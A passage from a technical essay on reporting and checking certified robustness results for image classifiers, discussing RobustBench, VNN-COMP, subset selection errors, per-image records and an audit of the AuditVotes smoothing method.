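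Each additional point of accuracy on the old test set came with about 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 set and 1.1 on the new ImageNet set. Later classifiers would have gained little on the new sets if years of tuning had mainly fitted the old ones. Recht and colleagues conclude that the lower accuracy on the new sets comes mostly from slightly harder images, though they could not rule out that tuning had inflated all the old results by a similar amount. They suggest that researchers may learn too little from each evaluation to fit the test set, or that networks trained in similar ways may be too alike for choosing among them to cause much overfitting.

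These results are reassuring for full test sets, but it is much easier to overfit to 500 images by accident. Suppose someone tries 20 equally good variants of a method and reports the best, and any two variants disagree on 10% of images. Each variant's score on 500 images then includes its own random error, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.1/(2\times500)}$, or one percentage point. On average, the best of the 20 scores will be 1.9 points too high. With 10,000 images, it would be 0.4 points too high.

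On ImageNet, Salman and colleagues report the best of up to 24 networks at each radius, measured on 500 images. Assuming the same 10% disagreement, picking the best of 24 would add roughly two points. Their gains over the 2019 method are between 7 and 11 points, so selection alone is unlikely to explain them. If a later method led by two points after a similar search, selection alone could explain the lead.

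A fresh random subset can show whether a method's lead holds on images that weren't used to tune it. Someone who has tuned a method on 500 CIFAR-10 test images still has 9,500 others, and needs to certify only the final version and its main competitor on 500 of them. If the two methods disagree on 12% of these images, the standard error of the difference in their certified accuracy is about 1.5 points. This is precise enough to confirm a five-point lead but not a two-point lead.

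## How shared benchmarks fix images and rules

A shared benchmark removes many of the differences between papers by giving every method the same images, perturbation sizes and rules. The organisers can also run the tests themselves, so nobody has to copy results from older papers. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) set up a public ranking of image classifiers. *VanillaBench* (2026) describes it as the most widely used standardised benchmark for adversarial robustness. The yearly verification competition, VNN-COMP, ranks verifiers, and Ladner and colleagues report its 2026 results. Neither RobustBench nor VNN-COMP ranks classifiers by certified accuracy.

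| | RobustBench | VNN-COMP 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Organisers | University researchers | Researchers from universities, a public research institute and a company |
| Images | All 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, or 5,000 random ImageNet images | Whoever proposes a set of tasks chooses its images |
| What the organisers run | Standard attacks on submitted networks | The submitted verifiers |
| What they take on trust | Results for networks they have not received | Proofs that no competitor refutes |
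| Response to errors | A stronger attack lowers the listed accuracy | A wrong answer costs 150 points |

### RobustBench measures resistance to attacks

RobustBench tests each network with AutoAttack, a fixed series of four attacks. Three use the network's gradients, which show how its output responds to small changes in each pixel. The fourth, Square Attack, tries random changes and uses only the network's output. Each attack runs only on the images that the network still classifies correctly after the previous attacks, and the final score is the share of all test images that it classifies correctly after all four.

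Like any accuracy under attack, this score is an upper limit on the network's true robustness. Croce and colleagues chose not to measure the lower limits that proofs provide, since these are often far below the true value. They also exclude classifiers that use randomness, including ordinary randomized smoothing, because randomness makes standard attacks less reliable.

A network trained for certification can therefore rank very low. *Initial Query*, a page on Nicholas Carlini's website, contains a copy of the CIFAR-10 table from about 2024. A five-layer network from the paper that introduced CROWN-IBP ranks 88th of 95 entries, with 32.64% accuracy under attack at an ℓ∞ size of 8/255. Its certified accuracy is 32.24%, so almost all of its accuracy under attack is proven. The top entry has 71.07% accuracy under attack, and the table gives no certified accuracy for it.

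For ImageNet, Croce and colleagues drew 5,000 of the 50,000 validation images at random, fixed the list and published the image numbers. Everyone can therefore test on the same images, but small gaps in the ranking remain uncertain. In the notes to the RobustBench code, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues list the top two ImageNet networks at 59.68% and 59.56%, a difference of six images. Each figure has a 95% margin of about 1.3 points as an estimate for the full validation set. The difference would be statistically significant only if the two networks disagreed on fewer than ten of the 5,000 images.

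The same notes contain an accidental example of how a small subset can mislead. A tutorial runs two attacks on 50 CIFAR-10 images, and the network keeps 52% accuracy. The full series of attacks on all 10,000 images leaves the same network with 59.53%. Adding attacks cannot raise accuracy on a given set of images, so the 50 images must be harder than average. The gap of 7.5 points is close to the standard error for 50 images, which is about seven points.

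Some settings still vary between entries. Croce and colleagues treat resizing and cropping as part of an ImageNet network's design, so these steps can differ between networks. In the 2024 copy of the CIFAR-10 table, seven entries have notes listing a limit of about 7.9/255 instead of 8/255.

### What RobustBench checks again

To enter the ranking, researchers need a public paper and must share the trained network, but can do so privately. Croce and colleagues then run AutoAttack themselves. They temporarily accept some results without the network if its developers have run AutoAttack, but they mark these entries as unverified and may remove them.

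Repeating the attacks with different random seeds hardly changes the result. Croce and colleagues tested four networks with four seeds each, and the standard deviation of accuracy under attack was at most 0.018 percentage points. One run took between 1.6 and 15.1 hours on a single V100 graphics card.

On the benchmark's 5,000 ImageNet images, different versions of the PyTorch and torchvision libraries changed the same network's clean accuracy by up to 0.16 percentage points, or eight images. Croce and colleagues suspect small differences in how the libraries resize images, and they specified which versions to install. They do not expect the overall ranking to depend on this, but the top two entries are separated by fewer than eight images.

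### Three corrections and their causes

The largest correction was to a network whose developers had reported 52.4% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10. AutoAttack reduced this to 18.50%. Square Attack accounted for more than ten percentage points of the drop, although it ran last and uses less information about the network than the other three attacks. This suggested that the gradients were unreliable for finding the network's weaknesses. Croce and colleagues ran Square Attack again with 30 random starts instead of one, and accuracy fell to 7.40%. (The ranking in their paper lists 7.15%, a difference of 25 images.) AutoAttack now prints a warning whenever Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient attacks.

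A second network added a block based on differential equations to an existing robust network. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 71.28%, almost five points above the original network's 66.56%, and would have put it first in the 2024 copy of the table. A later test used images made by attacking the original network, which was easier to attack. On those images, the new network's accuracy fell to 64.20%, more than two points below the original's 66.56%.

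The third error was in the benchmark's own code and affected a separate ranking for ordinary image damage, such as blur and fog. The code enlarged each ImageNet picture from 224 to 256 pixels across and then kept only the central 224. The pictures were already the right size, so this step discarded about 23% of each one. When Croce and colleagues removed the step in May 2022, the top two entries changed places.

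The first two corrections were possible because a successful attack is easy to check. Anyone with the network can run it on the altered image. Exposing a false proof of robustness is much harder, because someone has to find an image that contradicts it, and this is the main difficulty for the verification competition.

### How the competition chooses tasks

VNN-COMP began in 2020. According to *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)* (2023), the number of teams and the size of the networks grew over its first three years, and common file formats and automatic installation made verifiers easier to use. In 2026, the organisers ran 13 verifiers on up to 3,373 tasks in the main track.

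Researchers propose sets of tasks, and a set enters the main track if at least half of the competing teams vote for it. The α,β-CROWN team, which won in 2026, had proposed seven of the 24 sets, but it made some of them harder by removing tasks that a basic version of its own method could solve.

The selection rules differ between sets. The CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet sets use random test images that remain after such filtering. The traffic-sign set has three random images for each of three networks, with five perturbation sizes per image. The usual six-hour limit per set often determines the number of tasks and how long a verifier may spend on each.

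Teams choose their own settings and one of three cloud machines that cost the same. One machine has 64 processor cores and no graphics card, and the other two have different graphics cards. Ten of the 13 verifiers ran on the same type of machine, with an A10G card, which limits the effect of hardware differences. In 2025, teams had to fix their settings before the organisers published the final tasks. This makes it harder to tune a verifier to individual images, but teams can still tune to the several networks that return year after year.

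The scoring rules also affect the ranking. The best verifier on each set gets 100 points and the others get a proportional share, so one task in a set of 12 is worth about as much as 90 tasks in a set of 1,080. A wrong answer loses 15 times as many points as a correct one gains, so guessing raises a verifier's score only if more than 15 out of 16 guesses are right.

### Why solved tasks are not certified accuracy

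α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of the 3,373 tasks, or 94%. This is not a certified accuracy, even for the image classifiers among the networks. In 1,182 of those tasks, the verifier found a counterexample. The competition counts this as a success for the verifier, while certified accuracy counts it as a failure of the network.

Filtering creates a second difference. Researchers often remove misclassified images before they run a verifier, because there is no correct prediction to certify. This saves time and does no harm when they compare verifiers on one network. But the resulting percentage has a different denominator. If a network classifies a share $c$ of all test images correctly, and a verifier certifies a share $v$ of those, then

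$$\text{certified accuracy}=c\,v.$$

Reporting $v$ instead can change which of two networks ranks higher. The table shows the five-layer network from RobustBench and a newer seven-layer network from the 2026 competition, both on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

| Network | Correct on clean images | Certified, all images | Certified, correctly classified images only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five layers | 44.73% | 32.24% | 72.1% |
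| Seven layers | 57.19% | 35.49% | 62.1% |

The newer network has certificates for more images, but it looks ten points worse after filtering because most of the many additional images it classifies correctly are too close to a wrong class to certify. Multiplying by clean accuracy recovers the right figure if clean accuracy was measured on the full test set or the same unfiltered sample.

Stronger filters make the conversion harder. For one set of tasks with vision transformers, the α,β-CROWN team removed every CIFAR-10 image for which an attack with 1,000 restarts succeeded. It also removed the images that a simple verifier could easily certify, then drew 100 of the remaining images at random for each network. If the easy images make up a share $e$ of the test set, the remaining ones a share $h$, and a verifier certifies a share $s$ of the sample, the estimated certified accuracy is

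$$e+h\,s.$$

Suppose that $e$ is 40% and $h$ is 10%. A verifier that certifies half of the sample has a certified accuracy of 45% on the full test set, and one that certifies 90% of the sample has 49%. A gap of 40 points in the competition therefore corresponds to four points on the full test set, which readers can calculate only if they know $e$ and $h$.

Konstantin Kaulen proposed another set of tasks, Challenging Certified Training, and chose its images by how long they took to verify. Kaulen trained six networks with MTL-IBP and ran the verifier α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. For each network, Kaulen then picked four images that took up to 100 seconds, three that took between 100 and 1,000, and three that remained undecided.

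| Dataset and perturbation size | Network | Certified accuracy | Undecided images | Selected tasks already solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 66.04% | 6.58% | 7 of 10 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 60.28% | 14.33% | 7 of 10 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 35.49% | 1.34% | 7 of 10 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 34.60% | 1.32% | 7 of 10 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 27.81% | 2.36% | 7 of 10 |
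| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 28.35% | 4.01% | 7 of 10 |

Certified accuracy ranges from 28% to 66% across the networks, but the last column is the same for all of them because of how Kaulen chose the tasks. The selection suits its purpose of giving verifier developers hard problems to work on.

Such problems also matter because they could change which network ranks higher. In the full results for CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the standard network leads the wide one by 5.8 points, but the wide network has more than twice as many undecided images. If most of those are robust, the wide network is better. The undecided images of all six networks took about 35 days of computing time.

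### Wrong answers in the competition

For most tasks, the organisers do not know the right answer in advance. A valid counterexample from one verifier shows that any other verifier's proof for the same task is wrong. If no verifier finds a counterexample, every proof counts as correct.

Two sets of tasks test for false proofs directly. One hides counterexamples that common attacks are unlikely to find, and the other turns logic puzzles with known solutions into networks. The α,β-CROWN team warns that its vision-transformer tasks, by contrast, may not expose faulty verifiers, because it removed almost all the images with counterexamples. It deliberately kept some in the CIFAR-100 set, where they make up about 18% of the tasks.

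The 2026 results list 1,135 wrong answers or missing counterexamples, 955 of them from a new verifier, Agate. Its developer, David Shriver, traced the problem to a late bug in the output code that made its counterexamples invalid. Agate finished last with a score of zero, despite 254 proofs that counted as correct. Shriver has since fixed the bug, but the ranking reflects the version the organisers ran. α,β-CROWN had one wrong answer. The runner-up, Vibecheck, which its developers created with the AI programming tool Claude Code, had none on the list.

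The organisers also changed a rule that could count two contradictory answers as correct. In earlier years, they accepted counterexamples that were just outside a task's limits. If a prediction was stable up to a perturbation size of 2/255 but changed just beyond it, one verifier could earn points for proving it stable and another for submitting an image slightly over the limit.

Since 2026, the altered image has to stay exactly within the limit, and the organisers check it with fixed software versions. If the network's outputs miss the required values by no more than 0.0001, the verifier still gets its points, but the result cannot invalidate anyone else's proof. This prevents the contradiction without penalising small rounding differences. Verdicts can still depend on hardware, as they did in 2025, because the organisers run the check on the processor of whichever machine the team chose.

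Proofs are still the weak point. Ladner and colleagues plan to explore using known answers to judge the tasks that have them. In the longer term, they want verifiers to output proofs that another program can check.

### An early leaderboard for certified methods

The RobustBench website refers readers interested in proofs to the survey by Li and colleagues, which came with its own leaderboard. They put more than 20 verification and training methods into one open-source toolbox and published the full results on a website. They describe this as the first large-scale benchmark for certified robustness. Running all methods in shared code removes many differences in implementation, and CTBench later did the same for six training methods.

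Later progress has made parts of the survey out of date. In its overview, complete verifiers scale to CIFAR-10 networks at most, and only randomized smoothing scales to ImageNet. By 2026, α,β-CROWN could decide 96% to 98% of the test images for Kaulen's two TinyImageNet networks, though certified training had made those networks easier to verify. MTL-IBP, the method used to train them, dates from 2024, so earlier leaderboards cannot include it, and a new method that beats every entry on one of them may still be behind the current best.

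## Publishing a result that others can check

To check a certified accuracy, a reader needs to know which images the researchers certified, the settings they used, and the result for each image. Papers usually report only the percentage and some of the settings. The rest fits in a small text file, and the certification program already computes nearly all of it.

### What to publish

| What to publish | What can go wrong without it |
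|---|---|
| The numbers of the certified images, the loading order, and a checksum of the dataset | "The first 500 ImageNet images" can mean ten classes of fish and birds or a fair sample |
| The rule that fixed the subset, and the date | The best of 20 blocks of 500 CIFAR-10 images is about four points too high |
| One line per image | A run that stopped early looks complete, and nobody can make a paired comparison |
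| The treatment of abstentions, time-outs and wrong predictions | Two papers divide by different numbers of images |
| For smoothing: σ, noise draws, α, radius formula, image size and pixel scale | Using 10,000 draws instead of 100,000 can cost almost five points at 3σ |
| For a verifier: name, version, settings and time limit | The same network can score 0.6% or 64.4% |
| Hardware, library versions and numerical precision | A limit of 1,000 seconds allows more computation on a faster machine |
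| The trained network, with a checksum | A retrained network can differ by several points |
| The seeds for training, subset and noise | Nobody can repeat the run exactly |
| An interval, and the kind of error it covers | Readers take the spread over training seeds for the whole error |
| The number of variants tried on these images | The best of 20 equal variants is about two points too high on 500 images |

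A checksum is a short code calculated from the contents of a file. Two people who get the same checksum almost certainly have the same file.

The released 2019 record for CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.25 shows how much the treatment of abstentions matters. The smoothed classifier labels 374 of the 500 images correctly and 83 wrongly, and abstains on 43. The 214 images that pass at radius 0.5 are 42.8% of all 500 images, 46.8% of those with a prediction, and 57.2% of those with a correct prediction. Only the first figure is the certified accuracy, but a paper could report any of the three under that name.

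For smoothing, the per-image record should contain the exact vote counts as well as the radii, so that others can recalculate the radius for another α or with another formula. The 2019 files give only radii, to three significant digits, so a radius of 0.378 could have come from any of about 50 vote counts.

### A sample record and a sentence for the paper

This invented record describes a smoothing run. The lines at the top apply to the whole run, and each later line describes one image.

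```
# data: CIFAR-10 test file, original order, SHA-256 in checksums.txt
# subset: 500 random images, seed 2026, fixed 3 March before any run
# network: model.pt, SHA-256 in checksums.txt, training seed 1
# sigma=0.25  n0=100  n=100000  alpha=0.001
# pixels from 0 to 1, noisy copies not clipped, float32
# PyTorch 2.3.1, one A100
index,label,guess,votes,draws,verdict,radius,noise_seed,seconds
17,7,7,98000,100000,certified,0.506,202600017,9.8
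42,3,5,90000,100000,certified,0.316,202600042,9.8
58,0,0,100000,100000,certified,0.953,202600058,9.8
63,4,4,50210,100000,abstained,0,202600063,9.8
```

The prediction on image 42 is stable but wrong, so the image counts as a failure at every radius. Using a separate noise seed for each image lets someone reproduce the result for one image without running the images before it.

A verifier's record needs the perturbation size and the verdict instead of the votes:

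```
index,label,prediction,size,verdict,seconds
17,7,7,2/255,proved,3.1
42,3,5,2/255,misclassified,0
58,0,0,2/255,refuted,0.4
63,4,4,2/255,timeout,1000
```

For each refuted image, the researchers should also save the altered image that changed the prediction, so that readers can run the network on it.

The paper itself needs only a sentence or two. With the counts from the 2019 file and the invented settings above, they could read:

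> We drew 500 random CIFAR-10 test images, using seed 2026, which we fixed before certification. At ℓ2 radius 0.5, 214 of them passed, giving a certified accuracy of 42.8%, with a 95% interval of 38.6% to 47.0% for the full test set. We used σ = 0.25, n = 100,000 and α = 0.001, and counted 43 abstentions as failures. The per-image record is in the supplement.

### What conference checklists leave out

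NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, requires a checklist with every paper. Researchers answer yes, no or not applicable to each question and briefly justify each answer. They may answer no if they have a good reason. Several questions overlap with the list above, but researchers writing about certification can answer yes to them and still leave out something important.

| What the NeurIPS checklist asks about | What a paper can still leave out |
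|---|---|
| Training and test details, such as data splits and settings | The numbers of the test images |
| Error bars, and the variation they cover | The error from the choice of images, if the bars cover only training seeds |
| Code and data, with instructions | Whether the released commands produced the printed figures |
| Hardware and computing time | The time limit per image and the treatment of time-outs |
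| Licences of existing data and code | Which version of the data the program loaded |

Other checklists fill some of these gaps. The Machine Learning Reproducibility Checklist, which Joelle Pineau developed and NeurIPS adopted in 2019, includes an item on explaining any excluded data, which should cover images left uncertified. The checklist of AAAI, a general AI conference, covers how researchers set random seeds and how many values they tried for each setting. ICLR, another large machine-learning conference, encourages a short statement on where readers can find the details needed to repeat the work. None of these covers per-image records, the treatment of undecided images, or the date the researchers fixed the subset.

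The 2019 paper shows that these gaps matter. Cohen and colleagues released their code, trained networks, commands and per-image records, and stated σ, n, α, the hardware and the time per image, so they would have done well on any of these checklists. Yet the released CIFAR-10 files do not match the number of images reported in the paper, and at least some do not match its α. General checklists have to work for every kind of paper, so adding a one-page supplement for certification would be more practical than lengthening the general ones.

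### Recovering α from the 2019 file

The mismatch in α is a good example of what a reader can find out from records alone. It shows in the largest radius in the CIFAR-10 file for σ = 0.25, which is 0.978. With 100,000 draws, the two candidate values of α give these caps on the radius:

$$\alpha=0.001:\quad 0.001^{1/100000}=0.999931,\quad \Phi^{-1}(0.999931)=3.811,\quad 0.25\times3.811=0.953$$

$$\alpha=0.01:\quad 0.01^{1/100000}=0.999954,\quad \Phi^{-1}(0.999954)=3.910,\quad 0.25\times3.910=0.978$$

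Readers can work out the number of draws and α by checking the next-largest radii as well as the cap, since those radii belong to images for which only a few draws were classified differently from the majority. The cap alone isn't enough, because 150,000 draws with α = 0.001 would also give 0.978.

| Votes lost | In the file | α = 0.01, 100,000 draws | α = 0.001, 100,000 draws | α = 0.001, 150,000 draws |
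|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.978 | 0.978 | 0.953 | 0.978 |
| 1 | 0.955 | 0.955 | 0.935 | 0.960 |
| 2 | 0.941 | 0.941 | 0.922 | 0.948 |
| 3 | 0.929 | 0.929 | 0.913 | 0.938 |
| 4 | 0.920 | 0.920 | 0.905 | 0.931 |

All five values match α = 0.01 with 100,000 draws. This is still an inference, because the file does not state its settings.

Another released file suggests that the mismatched one comes from an earlier run. It covers a network trained with σ = 1.00 and certified with σ = 0.50, and its largest radii are 1.91, 1.87 and 1.84, which fit α = 0.001. It also gives times in hours, minutes and seconds, as the released script does. The file with α = 0.01 gives them only in seconds, so a different version of the script must have written it. Cohen and colleagues state that they used α = 0.01 in one ImageNet experiment, in which they attacked a smoothed classifier.

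The difference in α hardly affects the results, consistent with Cohen and colleagues' report that certified accuracy is not very sensitive to α. Changing α from 0.01 to 0.001 would shrink radii near 0.25 by about 0.001, those near 0.5 by about 0.002 and those near 0.75 by about 0.005. No correctly classified image in the file has a radius close enough to 0.25 or 0.5 to lose its certificate there. At radius 0.75, three or four of the 133 certified images would lose their certificates, and certified accuracy would drop from 27% to 26%.

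### An audit that found the wrong probability

A check can also reveal a much larger error. In *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets*, Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026) audited only the image extension of AuditVotes, a 2026 method by Lai and colleagues that is mainly for networks that classify graphs.

The image version discards every noisy copy on which the network's confidence is 0.9 or lower. It then uses a lower bound on the winning class's share of the remaining votes in the usual radius formula. But the proof behind the formula requires the class's share of all noisy copies. Suppose the filter discards 90% of the copies, and one class gets 90% of the rest. The method would use a probability of 0.9, although only 9% of all copies were both kept and given that class.

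Dividing by the number of kept copies does not change which class wins. It breaks the proof because a small change to the image can also change how many copies the filter keeps. Khilji and colleagues show this with an image reduced to a single number, $a=-0.1$, and noise with σ = 1. The filter keeps noisy values below −1, which belong to class 0, and above 1, which belong to class 1. The share of kept copies in class 0 is

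$$\frac{\Phi(-0.9)}{\Phi(-0.9)+\Phi(-1.1)}=\frac{0.184}{0.184+0.136}=0.576,$$

and the formula turns this into a radius of 0.19. By symmetry, though, the prediction changes at zero, only 0.1 away. The correct calculation uses both classes' shares of all copies, 0.184 and 0.136:

$$R=\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\Phi^{-1}(0.184)-\Phi^{-1}(0.136)\right]=\tfrac{1}{2}\left[-0.9+1.1\right]=0.1$$

Khilji and colleagues applied both calculations to the released CIFAR-10 network at σ = 0.25, with 10,000 draws per image and a failure probability of 0.001. They used all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images and all 2,021 images in one version of CIFAR-10.1, the newer test set that Recht and colleagues built. The table gives the percentage of images with a correct prediction and a radius above 0.5.

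| Calculation | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Published formula, share of kept copies | 60.07% | 44.14% |
| Corrected formula, share of all copies | 32.02% | 17.52% |
| Ordinary smoothing without the filter | 39.17% | 23.95% |

The filter appears to raise certified accuracy by about 20 points with the published formula, but lowers it by six or seven with the corrected one. Choosing different test images would not have revealed the error, because it affects the calculation for every image.

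A valid formula can be too cautious, so the lower figures alone do not prove that any published certificate was false. Khilji and colleagues therefore attacked 128 CIFAR-10.1 images, searching for changes within the published radii that altered the prediction, and found such changes for 12. They confirmed each one with 250,000 new noisy copies of the original image and another 250,000 of the altered one. The chance of any false confirmation was at most 0.1%. The attack may have missed other false certificates, so 12 is a minimum for these images.

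### How the auditors made their own work checkable

Khilji and colleagues wrote a protocol for CIFAR-10.1 before they ran the network on it. It specified the dataset version, the use of all its images, the random seeds, the images to attack and the tests to confirm any successful attack. To choose the 128 images to attack, they combined each image number with a fixed piece of text, calculated a checksum of the result, sorted the images by checksum and took the first 128. This selection used neither labels nor predictions, so nobody could have steered it towards images that were easy to attack.

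They published checksums for the data files, the exact version of the audited code, a record for every image, and the scripts that turn the records into results. Each image has its own random stream, derived from a base seed and the image number. They also state that they add noise to pixel values between 0 and 1, before the network rescales them, and do not clip the noisy values to that range.

Their CIFAR-10 run uses the released network and filter and the published numbers of noise draws, but they do not call it an exact reproduction of the published results. The released code sets no seed for its noise, so nobody can recreate the original draws.

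Stored vote counts also let Khilji and colleagues improve a result without running a network again. In a separate experiment, they ran certification on all 2,000 images of another new test set, CIFAR-10.2, using a different filter that allows a valid certificate from the kept copies. The run took seven and a half hours on one graphics card. They later applied a tighter formula to the saved counts, which raised the number of certified images from 829 to 892 at radius 0.2 and from zero to 381 at radius 0.5. The count at 0.5 had been zero because the first formula could never give a radius above 0.294.

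Khilji and colleagues used the vote counts from ordinary smoothing to estimate what fewer draws would have given. If a record lists 90,000 votes for one class and 10,000 for the others, a program can pick a smaller number of those votes at random without replacement. With this method, they estimated that cutting network evaluations from 220 million to 94 million would have lowered the number of images certified at radius 0.5 from 529 to 522. The same method could make a paper that used 100,000 draws comparable with one that used 10,000, provided that the first paper's record includes the counts.

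They recalculated the CIFAR-10.2 radii with guaranteed bounds on every rounding error, and none of the certified totals at the three radii they report changed. But this confirms only the step from counts to radii. A mistake in the noise generator or the network would have produced wrong counts, and the recalculation would not have detected them.

### Checking a published figure

Most checks do not require repeating a whole experiment. The steps below are ordered roughly from fastest to slowest, with times for CIFAR-10. The times for smoothing 60 images, 500 images or the full test set assume 100,000 draws and the 15 seconds per image that Cohen and colleagues reported.

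| Step | What it needs | Time | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check the printed numbers | The paper | Minutes | Impossible percentages or radii |
| Recount the records | Per-image records | Minutes | Missing images, wrong totals, another α |
| Read the commands and the certification code | Released code | Hours | Another subset, a wrong denominator |
| Recertify 60 recorded images | Trained network | 15 minutes of computing | Another network or other image processing |
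| Certify 500 new random images | Trained network | 2 hours of computing | An easy subset or tuning to the old one |
| Attack certified images | Trained network | Hours of computing | False certificates |
| Certify the full test set | Trained network | 42 hours of computing | The sampling error itself |
| Retrain with several seeds | Training code | Days or more | A lucky training run |

With 500 images, every printed percentage must be a multiple of 0.2, and certified accuracy must be zero at any radius above the maximum that σ, n and α allow. The second rule reveals an error in a table near the beginning of the 2019 paper, which lists 19% certified accuracy on ImageNet at radius 2.0 with σ = 0.50. With 100,000 draws and α = 0.001, no certified radius at σ = 0.50 can exceed 1.91. The paper's detailed results give 0% at radius 2.0 for σ = 0.50 and 19% for σ = 1.00, so the table probably lists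 the wrong σ.

A reader checking the published record should count its lines, look for duplicates, compare the image numbers with the stated rule for choosing images, and check the labels against the dataset. The reader can then calculate the certified accuracy at a given radius by counting the images that were classified correctly and certified to at least that radius. If the record contains votes, the reader can also recalculate some of the radii.

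The most important lines of code to publish are those that choose the images, count the votes and set the denominator. In the AuditVotes code, one short passage discards low-confidence copies, and another replaces the requested number of draws with the number kept. Khilji and colleagues could trace the error through these two passages without running the code.

A reader can check the record by picking 60 of its lines at random and certifying the same images with fresh noise. If an image has a vote share of 90%, two runs of 100,000 draws with the same network and processing typically differ by about 130 votes. A gap of more than 500 therefore points to a different network, a different image or a different way of processing it. If all 60 lines pass, the reader can be 95% confident that at most 5% of the lines in the record would fail.

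When someone repeats a test on new images, with 500 images in each set, a result four points below the published one is no reason for suspicion, but a result ten points below is.

Khilji and colleagues spent about two and a half hours searching for false certificates and eight minutes confirming the 12 they found. One valid counterexample disproves a verifier's proof, but with smoothing the checker has to certify that the majority vote has really changed, which takes many more draws. A failed attack doesn't show that a certificate is correct, so for deterministic proofs it is useful to run a second verifier as well.

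A reader who finds a discrepancy should ask the researchers for the original record before drawing conclusions, because the mismatch may come from an old run left in the repository, as it did with the 2019 files.

### Cost, licences and small groups

Publishing records takes almost no additional computing time, and a record of 10,000 images, with one 60-character line per image, takes up about 0.6 megabytes. Checking results may also take less computing time than many researchers expect. The AuditVotes runs on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.1, including the attack, took just over five hours on one RTX 4070 Ti, a graphics card sold for home computers. Storing big networks and keeping old code usable are larger burdens, and ImageNet or a slow verifier can still make a full repeat impractical. In those cases, checking 60 recorded images is much better than checking none.

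Licences often forbid researchers to republish a dataset, but a record contains only image numbers, labels and results. Khilji and colleagues did not republish the CIFAR-10.1 images or their altered versions of them. The AuditVotes repository has no licence file, so they also left out its code and trained network. They identified the exact version and published checksums, so anyone who obtains the files can confirm that they match. Researchers who cannot release a network can publish its vote counts and let an outside group test it privately, as RobustBench does for its ranking.

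A more serious objection is that every new requirement takes up a larger share of a small group's time. But the list doesn't require anyone to certify more images. A group that can certify only 200 can still publish a checkable result, with a margin of error of about seven points. Most of the items are settings that a script can save automatically, and once one group shares such a script, others can reuse it. Reviewers who want a minimum could ask for the image list, the per-image record, the settings and the command that produced the results.

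Researchers who fix the subset in advance can still change their plans, as long as they say what they changed and whether they had already seen results. Khilji and colleagues did this when they applied the tighter formula to their old counts. They describe that work as a reanalysis, not an independent confirmation.

Openness can also put researchers at a disadvantage because it makes their mistakes easier to find. Readers can see the mismatches in the 2019 work only because Cohen and colleagues released far more than most researchers do. If reviewers punish small discrepancies in released files but accept papers with no files, researchers have a reason to release less.
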